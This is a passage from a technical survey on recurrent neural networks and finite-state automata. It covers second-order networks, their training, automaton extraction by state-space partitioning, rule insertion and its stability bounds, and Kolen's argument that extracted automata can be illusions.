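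A first-order network with an output layer can implement any DFA, but Goudreau and colleagues showed that this requires state splitting, which means replacing one state with two equivalent copies. Language 5 shows why. Suppose each state has its own unit. The unit for "both counts even" must switch on when the network reads a 0 and only the count of 0s was odd, and also when it reads a 1 and only the count of 1s was odd. The unit's input is the sum of one number for the previous state and one for the symbol, and it must exceed the threshold in both cases. If the two symbols are swapped, the input must not exceed the threshold in either case. But the two pairs of inputs have the same total, so no weights work.

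Splitting the state into two copies, one for each way of reaching it, solves the problem. All four states of language 5 need splitting, so a first-order network of this form needs eight units where a second-order network needs four. No state of language 4 needs splitting, so the number of extra units a first-order network needs depends on the language.

Goudreau and Giles, in *On recurrent neural networks and representing finite-state recognizers*, list an extra time step, which an end-of-string symbol provides, as another way to overcome the limits of a single layer. According to *Some DTRNN architectures cannot implement all FSM* (2002), a first-order network without an output layer can imitate any DFA if it reads a suitable end symbol and has one unit for each pair of state and symbol, plus one more, which makes five units for odd parity. Second-order weights are therefore not the only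 way to represent a DFA when networks read an end symbol, as those of Giles and colleagues did, but they allow smaller networks and may make learning easier.

Experiments that directly compared first-order and second-order networks found that the second-order design had a limited advantage in learning. On small grammars, the two learned and generalised about equally well, and both usually yielded the correct automaton. On a random ten-state grammar, the second-order networks converged faster and generalised better. But when both designs reached the same training error, the second-order solutions tended to generalise less well, although extraction still succeeded more often with them.

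The 2019 experiments by Wang and colleagues support the preference for second-order weights more strongly. On languages 1, 3 and 6, only networks that multiplied state and input were consistently accurate, although they had five to seven hidden units and Elman's design had ten. The difference in size makes the comparison fairer because it brings the numbers of weights between state units closer together. With two symbols, seven second-order units have 2 × 7² = 98 such weights, and ten first-order units have 10² = 100. In networks that contained both kinds of weights, training changed the second-order weights far more than the others.

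### Full gradients and a growing training set

In Giles, Chen and colleagues, in *Second-order recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference*, a 1991 conference paper, the group reported that its networks usually converged after about a hundred epochs. The paper on unknown grammars by Giles and colleagues describes the training in more detail. The networks learned through real-time recurrent learning, which updates the sensitivity of state unit i to the second-order weight W_lmn at every symbol as follows:

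∂S_i(t+1)/∂W_lmn = g′ × [ δ_il S_m(t) I_n(t) + Σ_j,k W_ijk I_k(t) ∂S_j(t)/∂W_lmn ]

Here g′ is the slope of the logistic function at the unit's current input, and δ_il is 1 if i equals l and 0 otherwise. The first term in the brackets is the weight's direct effect. It is zero unless the network is reading symbol n, so only the steps at which a symbol occurs contribute directly to the updates of its weights. The second term carries forward the weight's earlier effects, most of which a truncated gradient ignores. The program changed the weights after every string.

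Each string finished with an end symbol, which had its own input unit and its own N² weights. Only N of these weights mattered, because nothing followed the end symbol and the experimenter looked only at the output unit. These N weights acted as an output layer applied to the final state. Before the end symbol, the output unit could serve as ordinary memory because it didn't have to show the correct answer after every symbol.

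The training set grew in stages:

1. The program trained the network on a small selection of strings until it classified all of them correctly, or for at most 1,000 epochs.
2. It looked for misclassified strings in the rest of the training data and added ten of them to the selection.
3. It repeated these steps, usually for no more than about 20 cycles, until the network classified all the training data correctly.

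Giles and colleagues added only a few strings at a time so that the new strings would not pull the network too far towards a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve. They also found that training was faster and more reliable with strings in alphabetical order, short ones first and with equal numbers accepted and rejected, than with strings in random order. Elman also began with simple sentences, but he followed a fixed schedule, whereas Giles and colleagues used the network's errors to choose which strings to add next. They mention many experiments supporting their ordering but report no figures, so it is hard to judge how much each part of the procedure contributed.

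Watrous and Kuhn calculated the full gradient backwards through each string and adjusted the weights with BFGS, an algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how the error surface curves. Their networks had three state units and 32 weights, and were mathematically identical to Pollack's. For each language, they trained five networks on Tomita's own strings and tested them on all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols. They counted an answer as correct only if the output was above 0.9 for a valid string or below 0.1 for an invalid one.

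| Language | Accuracy of the best network | Accuracy of rejecting every string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 46.1% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 6 | 46.2% | 66.6% |
| 7 | 55.7% | 72.6% |

Two of the five networks were perfect on language 1 and two on language 2. Training with the full gradient produced no perfect network for the other five languages, even when a network fitted the training strings almost exactly. For example, the network that scored 78.3% on language 3 had a mean squared training error below one billionth.

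Watrous and Kuhn suspected that the training strings left too many alternatives open. To test this on language 4, they built a new training set by including each string of up to ten symbols with probability 0.1, which gives about 205 strings. Networks trained from the same starting weights as before now reached accuracies between 92% and 100%, compared with 21% to 61% earlier. The best network classified every string of up to 15 symbols correctly.

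Using a larger network did not make up for having too little data. On language 5, increasing the number of state units from three to 11 raised the number of weights from 32 to 288. All five of the larger networks fitted Tomita's strings closely, but their accuracy on the test was only 39% to 63%. Blair and Pollack's two-unit networks later learned automata of the correct size for languages 4 and 6 from Tomita's strings, so those strings can be sufficient for some networks, though not reliably for others.

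The journal version, *Induction of Finite-State Languages Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1992), attributes solutions that "correctly recognize strings of arbitrary length" to the use of the complete gradient and sufficient training examples. Testing strings up to a finite length cannot establish that a network does this. Both successful networks for language 1 were correct on every string of up to 15 symbols, but one failed on a string of 100 ones. Its state units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol, and its output fell to near zero.

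### The partition algorithm

Giles and colleagues called their extraction method dynamic state partitioning. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe it as "a-priori quantization", because the experimenter lays a regular grid over the state space before seeing where the state vectors lie. The algorithm has six steps:

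1. Divide the range of each of the N state units, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This cuts the state space into q^N cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial state vector the start state of the automaton, and store the vector.
3. Take the oldest state that has not yet been explored. Set the network to its stored vector and let it read each symbol once, starting from that vector each time.
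4. If a symbol leads to a cell that is not yet a state, make it one, store the new vector and record the transition. If the cell is already a state, record the transition and discard the vector.
5. Mark a state as accepting if the network would accept a string that ended at the stored vector.
6. When every state has a transition for every symbol, minimise the automaton.

This is a breadth-first search, which tries all strings of one symbol before any of two. Step 4 prunes the tree of strings, which would otherwise grow forever, by discarding every vector that returns to a known cell. The search must end because the number of cells is finite, and it usually reaches far fewer than all q^N of them.

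Omlin and Giles illustrate the algorithm with a network of two state units and q = 3, and extract the automaton that accepts strings without three 0s in a row. The activations in the next table are invented, but they lead to the same automaton. The cell boundaries are at 0.33 and 0.67 for each unit, and the network accepts a string if the first unit ends above 0.5.

| State | First reached by | Stored vector | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accepts |
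|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.80, 0.55), new state B | (0.95, 0.05), back to A | yes |
| B | 0 | (0.80, 0.55) | (0.70, 0.90), new state C | (0.60, 0.20), new state D | yes |
| C | 00 | (0.70, 0.90) | (0.10, 0.80), new state E | (0.85, 0.15), back to A | yes |
| D | 01 | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.75, 0.45), back to B | (0.92, 0.08), back to A | yes |
| E | 000 | (0.10, 0.80) | (0.05, 0.75), back to E | (0.15, 0.40), new state F | no |
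| F | 0001 | (0.15, 0.40) | (0.08, 0.70), back to E | (0.12, 0.38), back to F | no |

The search reaches six of the nine cells. Minimisation begins with the accepting states A, B, C and D in one group and the rejecting states E and F in another. A 0 takes C to a rejecting state, so C leaves its group. A 0 takes B to C, so B leaves as well. A and D behave alike on both symbols, as do E and F, so each pair merges. The minimised automaton has four states, which stand for no 0 at the end of the string, one 0, two 0s, and the trap state after three.

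With q = 2, extraction from the same network gives a wrong automaton. The boundaries are at 0.5, so the vectors after 0 and after 00, (0.80, 0.55) and (0.70, 0.90), fall into the same cell. The algorithm records a loop and discards the vector for 00, so it never processes 000, which the network would reject. The extracted automaton has two states, both accepting, and minimisation merges them into a single state that accepts every string.

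Even at q = 3, the algorithm examines only one vector per cell. Four different vectors fall into the cell of state A, but the program tests the effect of reading a 0 only from the first. If a 0 took one of the others to a different cell, the automaton would not show it. For the same reason, a different search order can produce a different automaton, as Giles and colleagues acknowledged.

### An alternative that checks for conflicts

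Watrous and Kuhn based the boundaries on the network's activations on a set of strings. They made a histogram of the activations for each state unit and put a boundary midway between each pair of neighbouring peaks. A program then followed the strings through the resulting cells and filled in a transition table.

Two kinds of conflict could arise. If the same symbol led from one cell to two different cells, the program moved or removed boundaries to merge those two cells. If strings with different answers ended in the same cell, it split the cell by moving or adding a boundary. It started again after every change. If no arrangement removed all the conflicts, Watrous and Kuhn concluded that the network might have no finite-state interpretation. Extraction with a regular grid does not reveal this possibility, because the partition algorithm always produces a deterministic automaton.

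In practice they often used an approximation that treated two vectors as the same state if no unit differed between them by more than a threshold. They obtained a correct automaton from each of the five networks that had correctly classified every string of up to ten symbols, and three of these automata were already minimal. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.00001, so no single threshold suited all the networks.

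One of the correct automata came from the network that failed on a string of 100 1s. The conflict check covers only the recorded strings, and the network's states began to oscillate only on longer strings. Another network for language 1 wrongly rejected strings of nine and ten 1s. Its automaton described strings of fewer than eight 1s, so extraction reproduced roughly the same kind of error.

### Choosing an automaton for an unknown grammar

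Different values of q often give different automata, and an experimenter who does not know the grammar needs some way to choose between them. Giles and colleagues tried making this choice for a random ten-state automaton generated by a program, which they did not look at until they had chosen. They quote an estimate of roughly 3 × 10^17 ten-state automata over two symbols, too many to check one by one.

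The researchers trained two networks with six state units and two with ten. The training data were the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, which include every string of up to eight symbols and nearly all those of nine. Both larger networks and one of the smaller ones learned all the strings within 1,000 epochs.

One ten-unit network gave a ten-state automaton at q = 2, and the six-unit network gave the same automaton at q = 2, 3 and 4. The other extracted automata all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. The researchers chose the automaton that was small and appeared most often, a rule they called an "Occam's razor assumption". It was exactly the automaton that had generated the data. Because the two networks had different sizes and starting weights, they were unlikely to produce the same wrong automaton by chance.

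The networks made errors, usually on fewer than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the automaton made none on strings of any length. Giles and colleagues found this pattern in most of their networks and attributed it to errors that accumulate in the state vector as the network reads a long string.

They also extracted automata during training from a four-unit network learning language 4. The minimised automaton started small, grew, and then shrank to four states at every value of q they tried. Van Rossem and Saxe much later observed a similar rise and fall in networks that learned parity. Before the network had learned the language, a higher q gave a larger automaton. When the automaton's size no longer depended on q, this was therefore a sign that the network had learned the grammar, and the experimenter could see it without knowing the correct number of states.

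### Omlin and Giles's test of extracted automata

Omlin and Giles replaced the comparison between networks with a rule that needs only one network. They extracted automata at q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and took the first that was consistent, that is, labelled every training string correctly. In the invented example above, the automaton for q = 2 accepts 000. If the training set includes 000 as an invalid string, this automaton is inconsistent, and extraction continues at q = 3.

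In 1996 they tested the rule on a random ten-state DFA. They trained 25 networks with eight state units for each of five training-set sizes, 125 networks in all, and compared the errors of the networks with those of the smallest consistent automata. With 1,000 training strings, the error rates were:

| | Strings of up to 15 symbols | Strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 0.84% | 4.59% |
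| Smallest consistent automata | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks misclassified about 550 and the automata about seven. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks' error rate was more than five times as high, while the automata's hardly changed. With training sets of 300 and 50 strings, the automata's advantage shrank or vanished.

The search procedure helps to explain both results. It finds each cell by the shortest route and then stops following that route, so it uses the network mostly on short strings. In the example above, the longest strings it tried had five symbols. A well-trained network is usually correct on such strings, because they resemble its training data and leave little time for the state vector to drift. For longer strings, the automaton treats a return to a known cell as a return to the same state. If the network has learned approximately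 the right transitions, this removes the drift and makes the automaton more accurate than the network.

If the network has learned the wrong transitions, the errors already appear on short strings, and the extracted automaton contains them too. This was hard to avoid with the smallest training set. Fifty strings can be labeled in only 2^50, or about 10^15, ways, far fewer than the estimated number of ten-state automata. Many ten-state automata therefore fit a typical set of 50 labels, and neither training the network nor applying the rule can determine which one generated the data.

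### Why the first consistent automaton tends to be simple

With eight state units, there are 256 cells at q = 2, 6,561 at q = 3 and 65,536 at q = 4. The number of cells limits the number of states, so trying coarser grids first favours small automata without measuring simplicity directly. The rule allows larger automata only when the coarser grids fail to fit the data.

A standard argument shows why this preference helps. Suppose an experimenter draws m training strings at random. An automaton with an error rate above ε fits all of them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). If there are M automata of a given size, the chance that any of the inaccurate ones fits is at most M e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

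ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every automaton of that size that fits the training strings has an error rate of at most ε on new strings drawn the same way. For ten states, M is about 3 × 10^17. With δ = 0.05, ε is then 4.3% for 1,000 training strings, 14% for 300 and 86% for 50. There are more automata at larger sizes, so a perfect fit gives less assurance about them.

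The limit is pessimistic, since the automata from 1,000 strings did much better than 4.3%. Still, it fits the pattern of the results, because consistency with the training strings is strong evidence that an automaton is accurate when there are 1,000 strings, but almost no evidence with 50. The limit does not apply to strings of 1,000 symbols if the training strings were short. Success at that length depends on whether the automaton has the right transitions, which the training strings test only indirectly.

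The rule is not guaranteed to find the correct automaton or the smallest consistent one. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample is NP-hard, and no known algorithm is fast in all cases. The rule avoids this search by choosing only among the automata extracted from one network at successive values of q. If the network has learned a different grammar, the correct automaton may not be among them.

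A higher q does not always make finer distinctions. The activations 0.45 and 0.55 fall into different intervals at q = 2 but into the same one at q = 3, because the boundaries are then at 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 0.5. Increasing q can therefore remove a distinction the automaton needs, and the first consistent automaton may be larger than one extracted at a higher q. The selection rule also compares each automaton only with the training labels, so it selects for accuracy on those labels rather than fidelity to the network.

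Blair and Pollack cite Casey's result that if a network robustly behaves as a finite automaton, the partition method recovers that automaton once the grid is fine enough. Robustly here means that small disturbances do not change the network's transitions. But the rule may stop earlier, at a coarser grid whose automaton happens to fit the training strings. Several of Blair and Pollack's own networks also did not meet Casey's condition. They appeared to have learned non-regular languages, which no finite automaton can match at any value of q.

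## Inserting known rules into networks and correcting them by training

A researcher who knows all or part of an automaton can write the known transitions directly into the weights of a second-order network. Omlin and Giles developed such an encoding in the early 1990s and set out to prove that, with large enough weights, the network agrees with the automaton on strings of any length. They also inserted incomplete or incorrect rules and used training to complete or correct them.

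### Writing a transition into the weights

For an automaton with n states, Omlin and Giles use n + 1 state units, one for each state and one for the output. The network accepts a string if the output unit ends above 0.5. Every unit has a bias of −H/2, which keeps it low unless another unit switches it on. To encode a transition from state j to state i on symbol k, they set at most three weights:

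- The weight W_ijk from unit j to unit i is +H, which switches unit i on.
- The weight W_jjk from unit j to itself is −H, which switches unit j off. If the transition is a loop, i and j are the same and the weight is +H.
- The weight from unit j to the output unit is +H if state i accepts and −H if it rejects.

All other weights are 0. At the start of a string, the unit for the start state has an activation of 1 and the other state units have 0.

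Tomita's language 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, provides an example. Let A, B and C be the states after no 0, one 0 and two 0s, and let T be the trap state. With H = 8, every bias is −4. Suppose the network is exactly in state B and reads a 0, which should take it to C:

| Unit | Total input | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.018 |
| B | −4 − 8 = −12 | 0.000006 |
| C | −4 + 8 = 4 | 0.982 |
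| T | −4 | 0.018 |
| Output | −4 + 8 = 4 | 0.982 |

The network is now in state C and would accept. If it reads another 0, it moves to T in the same way, but with a small error. The automaton has a transition from A to B on 0, so unit A passes its leftover activation of 0.018 to unit B. This raises B's input from −4 to −3.86 and its activation to 0.021. The encoding works on long strings only if such errors cannot build up.

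### Why the weights must be large

The simplest case is a unit whose state loops back to itself and receives nothing from other units. If its activation is x, its next input is Hx − H/2, so its next activation is

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(H(1 − 2x)/2))

When the network reads the same symbol repeatedly, it applies h each time. An activation of 0.5 is a fixed point for every H, and h is steepest there, with a slope of H/4. As in the hand-built parity network, small differences shrink if this slope is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the critical value of H is 4 here, compared with 2 in that network. When H is below 4, high and low signals both converge to 0.5.

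Above H = 4, two stable fixed points appear, one on each side of 0.5, and they always add up to 1:

| H | Low fixed point | High fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.855 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| 8 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

A value of H just above 4 is enough for a single loop but not for an automaton that changes state. When the network moves to a new state, that state's unit usually still has a small activation from earlier leaks, and its weight of −H on itself turns this into inhibition. In the odd-parity automaton with H = 5, for example, the activation of the current state's unit drops with each pair of symbols in the string 010101… and reaches 0.43 after 28 symbols. With H = 6, it settles near 0.90.

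### Tests and guarantees

Omlin and Giles tested the encoding on a randomly generated automaton with 100 states and two symbols. The network had 101 state units and therefore 20,402 possible second-order weights, of which the encoding set at most 600. They raised H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 and tested each network on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols. Errors fell sharply between H = 5 and H = 6, and there were none above H = 6.3.

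Omlin and Giles repeated the test with automata of 10, 100 and 1,000 states in a companion report, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1994). On strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks made no errors above H = 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 respectively, so the required weight was almost the same for all three sizes. They also cite a personal communication from Peter Tiňo that important weights in trained networks are often close to 6.

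A guarantee for every automaton requires larger weights, because leaks can add up in two ways. First, several states may lead to the same state on the same symbol. If r low units, each with activation x, feed a unit that should stay low, its next activation is h(rx) instead of h(x). Iterating this from x = 0 gives a low fixed point only if H is above about 7.2 for r = 2, 9.7 for r = 5 and 16.9 for r = 100.

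Second, the output unit receives a signal from every state unit. When H is large, each low unit has an activation of about e^(−H/2). In the worst case, all n − 1 low units push the output in the opposite direction from the single high unit, and the network gives the right answer only if their activations add up to less than about 0.5. H must therefore exceed roughly 2 ln(2n), which is 10.6 for 100 states and 15.2 for 1,000.

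The two reports from 1994 give different guaranteed values for what appears to be the same 100-state automaton. The first gives 10.4, but its proof assumes that low signals settle at the fixed point of h even when other units leak into them. It also requires a unit's total input to stay below 0.5, although the logistic function reaches 0.5 when the input is 0. Correcting only this second point would raise the value to about 10.7. The companion report includes the leaks when calculating the fixed points and gives 13.8. According to Forcada's summary, the analysis published in 1996 gives a value of H that is always greater than 4 and grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of units, which agrees with the estimate above.

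Random automata need much less because they are far from the worst case. On a given symbol, each state has one incoming transition on average, and about 37% of states have none. A unit without incoming transitions receives no leaks, so its activation drops back to its minimum. Leaks into the output unit also partly cancel, because some arrive through weights of +H and others through weights of −H.

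To show that harder automata exist, Omlin and Giles took ten random 100-state automata and redirected more and more of the transitions on 0 to a single accepting state. The value of H needed to classify 100 strings of 100 symbols generally rose until about 75% of the states led there. It then fell, because an automaton that almost always moves to the same state is easy to imitate.

The proofs concern networks that a researcher has constructed. Omlin and Giles state that they do not claim training can find such a solution. The results therefore show that second-order networks can implement stable automata, but not that trained networks do.

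### First-order networks and other encodings

Paolo Frasconi, Marco Gori, Marco Maggini and Giovanni Soda had already encoded automata in first-order networks for speech recognition. According to Omlin and Giles, their method first converts the automaton into an equivalent one with more states. Each state has its own unit, and three additional layers compute the transitions with approximate versions of logical AND and OR. Early versions could not encode automata with cycles, except loops from a state to itself, but a later version handled any DFA.

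A transition in this network usually takes several time steps. The unit for the old state gradually switches off while the unit for the new state switches on, at a speed that depends on the input and on the weights of the units' connections to themselves. This was useful for speech, where the same sound can vary in length. Omlin and Giles's network completes a transition at every symbol, which suits strings better than continuous signals.

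Frasconi and colleagues put the known rules in one subnetwork, trained a second on examples, and used a third to combine their outputs. Omlin and Giles instead used a single network, in which training could change the inserted rules along with everything else.

The second-order encoding is smaller. For an automaton with 100 states and two symbols, the formulas give upper limits of 101 units, 600 second-order weights and 101 biases for the second-order method, and 698 units and 21,594 weights for the first-order method. The first-order network's extra units also provide its variable timing.

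In 2000, Forcada, Rafael Carrasco and others extended stable encodings to several first-order and second-order designs, including Elman's, using weights similar to those of Omlin and Giles. Their encodings also covered automata that produce an output symbol at every step instead of a single answer at the end. Jiří Šíma had shown in 1997 that a network with smooth units, such as logistic ones, can stably imitate any recurrent network of threshold units on inputs of any length. Older constructions with threshold units therefore carry over to the kind of network that gradient descent can train.

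Some of those constructions use far fewer units than the automaton has states. Bill Horne and Don Hush proved in 1996 that, with unrestricted weights and several layers, the number of threshold units needed grows only as the square root of the number of states. Omlin and Giles could insert or change a single transition by setting a few weights, but that method does not work in these smaller networks because they do not have one unit per state.

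### Training with partial knowledge

A researcher who knows only some of the transitions can encode those and give the other weights small random values. The network for a ten-state automaton with two symbols has 242 second-order weights. Five known transitions determine at most 15 of them, and training can adjust the rest freely.

The random weights add further unwanted signals. Omlin and Giles extended their analysis to networks in which all the remaining weights lie between −W and W. They concluded that such a network can still run a fully encoded automaton correctly if W is small enough compared with H. How small W must be also depends on the size of the network and on how many states lead to the same state. Their analysis applies to the network before training, but gradient descent may then change any of its weights.

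Inserting rules shortened training. Omlin and Giles (1992), in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, report that even weak hints seemed to make networks converge about ten times faster. Giles and Omlin (1992), in *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, report "orders of magnitude" improvements in training time on simple grammars, even when they inserted a small fraction of the transitions, with no apparent loss in generalisation. In 1994 they described the saving as "proportional" to the amount of knowledge inserted. This fits poorly with a very large saving from a small fraction of the transitions, unless they meant only that more knowledge saved more time.

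A few hints may have a large effect because of how they change the starting weights. When all the weights are small, differences between state vectors shrink at every symbol, as they did at first in Elman's networks. A few weights of size H preserve some of those differences from the start of training, so the error at the end of a string can depend on symbols near its beginning. If this is the main reason, some of the benefit comes from a few large weights, whether or not the inserted transitions are correct. Inserting the same number of random transitions would test this.

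A large H protects the inserted rules but also makes them hard to correct, because learning is slow where the logistic function is nearly flat. In the example with H = 8, the function's slope for units C and T is only about 7% of its maximum. With a smaller H, the network changes more easily, but it may lose correct rules as well as incorrect ones.

René Alquézar and Alberto Sanfeliu suggested a way to protect rules that the researcher is sure of during training, which is useful only if those rules are correct. As Forcada explains, they wrote an automaton's transitions as a system of linear equations in the network's weights. They could then restrict training to changes that keep those equations true, so that it fills in the missing transitions without altering the known ones.

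### Correcting wrong rules

If some of the inserted rules may be wrong, the researcher has to find out which ones training has changed. Giles and Omlin (1993), in *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules*, combined insertion with extraction for this purpose. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the supposed transitions into the weights and give the other weights small random values.
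2. Train the network on labelled strings.
3. Extract an automaton from the trained network by dividing its state space into cells.
4. Compare the extracted transitions with the inserted ones.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, tested the procedure on a known, randomly generated grammar. They inserted both correct and incorrect transitions into the networks. The automata extracted after training showed that the networks had kept the correct transitions and replaced the incorrect ones.

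The result shows that gradient descent can reach a correct solution despite an inserted error. But it covers a single grammar, and the researchers could recognise a successful revision because they knew the correct rules. With an unknown grammar, a difference between the inserted and extracted rules might also come from a mistake in training or extraction. Moreover, the training strings can expose a wrong transition only if it affects the label of at least one of them.

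It is hard to tell how much of a correction comes from training and how much from extraction. The experiments with ten-state automata showed that extracted automata can be more accurate than the networks they came from, so a revised rule is better evidence about the grammar than about the network's behaviour. Testing the network and the automaton on the same long strings would show whether both contain the correction.

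### Refining an automaton for protein structure

Maclin and Shavlik (1993), in *Using Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Improve Algorithms*, applied the idea to a practical problem for which nobody knew a correct automaton. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and the task was to predict whether each one belongs to a helix, a strand or a coil (any other structure). Maclin and Shavlik started with the Chou-Fasman algorithm, a widely used set of rules that finds likely starting points for helices and strands and extends them along the chain.

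They expressed the algorithm as an automaton whose states are helix, strand and coil. At each position, the next state depends on the previous state and on a window of neighbouring amino acids. One rule predicts a coil if the previous prediction was a helix and the window contains a pattern that breaks helices. Their system, FSKBANN, turns each condition in the rules into a unit and sets the weights so that the units follow the rules. It then adds links with small weights so that training can introduce new conditions. The network's last prediction becomes part of its next input. The network reads each protein once in each direction and adds the results, because the original algorithm extends helices and strands both ways.

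The data contained 21,623 amino acids in 128 segments from 106 proteins. Maclin and Shavlik randomly divided the segments into 85 for training and 43 for testing, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. They compared FSKBANN with the original algorithm and with standard networks that also had 28 hidden units but no inserted rules.

| Method | All amino acids correct | Helix | Strand | Coil |
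|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou-Fasman algorithm | 57.3% | 31.7% | 36.9% | 76.1% |
| Standard network | 61.8% | 43.6% | 18.6% | 86.3% |
| Standard network with feedback | 61.7% | 39.2% | 24.2% | 86.0% |
| FSKBANN | 63.4% | 45.9% | 35.1% | 81.9% |

Overall accuracy obscures much of the difference between the methods, because predicting a coil everywhere would have scored 54.5%. FSKBANN gained only 1.6 percentage points over the standard network, a statistically significant improvement, but it identified almost twice as many of the amino acids in strands. The correlation between predicted and actual strands, which penalises false predictions, also rose from 0.25 to 0.33, so FSKBANN was not simply predicting strands more often.

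Feedback alone did not improve a standard network's accuracy, so the advantage probably came from the inserted rules. The rules determined both the starting weights and the connections between hidden units, and the experiment did not test them separately. A network with the same connections but random starting weights would have shown how much each contributed.

The inserted rules helped at every training-set size that Maclin and Shavlik tried, from 10 to 85 items. The gain was surprisingly small with 10 items, where prior knowledge should matter most. They suggest that such small samples often contain unusual proportions of helices and strands, which skewed the training.

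Unlike Omlin and Giles, Maclin and Shavlik did not extract an automaton after training, although they planned to develop a method for doing so. Biologists therefore could not tell from the better predictions which Chou-Fasman rules had changed during training, or whether the trained network still followed a small set of rules.

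## Kolen's objection that extracted automata can be illusions

Omlin and Giles used extraction to find out which inserted rules training had changed. This works only if the extracted automaton describes the network it came from. John Kolen, who worked in the same laboratory as Pollack, disputed that assumption in *Fool's Gold* (1993). He argued that extraction can produce a finite automaton from a network that does not behave like one, because nearby state vectors may have very different futures and because the kind of machine an observer finds depends on how the observer measures the system.

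### Nearby vectors with different futures

Kolen began with the definition that minimisation relies on, in which two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction, however, first groups state vectors that are close together. Minimisation can later merge these groups but not split them, so grouping by distance is safe only if nearby vectors keep producing the same outputs.

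In some systems, nearby points move apart exponentially fast while staying within the same bounded region. This is called sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is one of the marks of chaos. One of Kolen's examples is a number x that doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part. The output is A if x is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher. The points 0.16 and 0.17 both give A, but one step later they are 0.32 and 0.34, which give A and B. To an observer who sees only the letters, the letter that follows an A seems random, although each value of x has exactly one successor.

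A finer grid does not solve the problem. With 1,000 equal intervals, each step stretches every interval over two. Keeping points that start in the same interval within 0.1 of each other takes about 10,000 intervals for ten steps and about ten million for twenty.

The partition algorithm of Giles and colleagues would not reveal this, because it follows only the first vector it finds in each region. Starting from 0.16 with Kolen's three regions, it would find 0.32 in the same region, record a loop and stop. The resulting automaton has one state and outputs A forever, while the system outputs A, A, B, A, B, A.

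Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave the same way. His network had three state units, hand-set weights and no input. It output A if the first unit's activation was negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01 and followed them all.

| Step | Position of the 1,000 points | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | inside the ball | A |
| 1 | still together, but stretched in one direction | B |
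| 7 | on both sides of the output boundary for the first time | A and B |
| 10 | ball shape no longer visible | A |
| 17 | beginning to spread along a two-dimensional sheet | A and B |
| 50 | spread over the whole attractor | A and B |

Some of the points gave different outputs at step seven, so by the definition above they had never been in the same state. Kolen argued that any extracted state of such a network will eventually split in this way, however small the cells. He added that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

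### The observers' paradox

Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagined a point moving round a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the point is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. The observer treats each run of r's and the run of l's after it as one sentence.

Suppose the point starts at 10 degrees and moves 100 degrees between observations. The table shows the first 18 observations, after which the sequence repeats. The second row shows the same 18 positions for an observer who divides the circle into three regions.

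| Regions | Record, divided into sentences |
|---|---|
| r (0–180°), l (180–360°) | rrll rrll rll rrll rrl |
| r (0–120°), c (120–240°), l (240–360°) | rrcl rcll rcl rccl rcl |

The point spends equal time in each region, so the numbers of r's, c's and l's in a sentence never differ by more than one. A slower point produces longer runs. If the observer collects sentences from many points moving at different speeds, the two-region record gives a language in which a run of r's is followed by a run of l's, and their lengths differ by at most one. Like the language of balanced parentheses, it is context-free but not regular. The same motion recorded with three regions gives a language that is context-sensitive but not context-free, because a stack that compares the c's with the r's has no count left for the l's.

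Kolen and Pollack found the same pattern with a single point whose speed varied slowly and chaotically. The division into sentences matters too, because even the two-region record can yield a context-sensitive language if each sentence also includes the next run of r's. They concluded that computational complexity arises from a physical system's behaviour together with the observer's measurements, and is not intrinsic to the system. Kolen applied this to extraction, arguing that the researcher's bias is what makes a network equivalent to a finite automaton.

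### How far the arguments apply to trained networks

Kolen's three-unit network shows that an extracted automaton can be an illusion, but nothing in the example suggests that training on a regular language would lead to similar weights. The network received no input strings and had no language to learn. Extraction with a fine enough grid also works on any network that meets Casey's condition of robustly behaving as a finite automaton, although Blair and Pollack's regularity test suggested that some trained networks do not meet it.

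In 2017 Wang and colleagues presented an experiment as an answer to Kolen. For each Tomita language they trained ten second-order networks, each with a different random initial state vector, and extracted 13 automata from every network by varying the number of clusters. On average 75% of the automata were correct, ranging from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1. They concluded that extraction is very insensitive to initial conditions. But each network kept the same initial vector throughout training and could adapt to it. The experiment does not test Kolen's argument, because they did not follow nearby vectors within one trained network.

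The observers' paradox depends on the observer's freedom to choose the output symbols and the sentence boundaries. When a network classifies strings, the task fixes the input symbols and the end of each string, and the experimenter compares one output unit with a threshold. This determines a single language. If that language is regular, its minimal automaton is the same no matter how the experimenter divides the state space into a grid.

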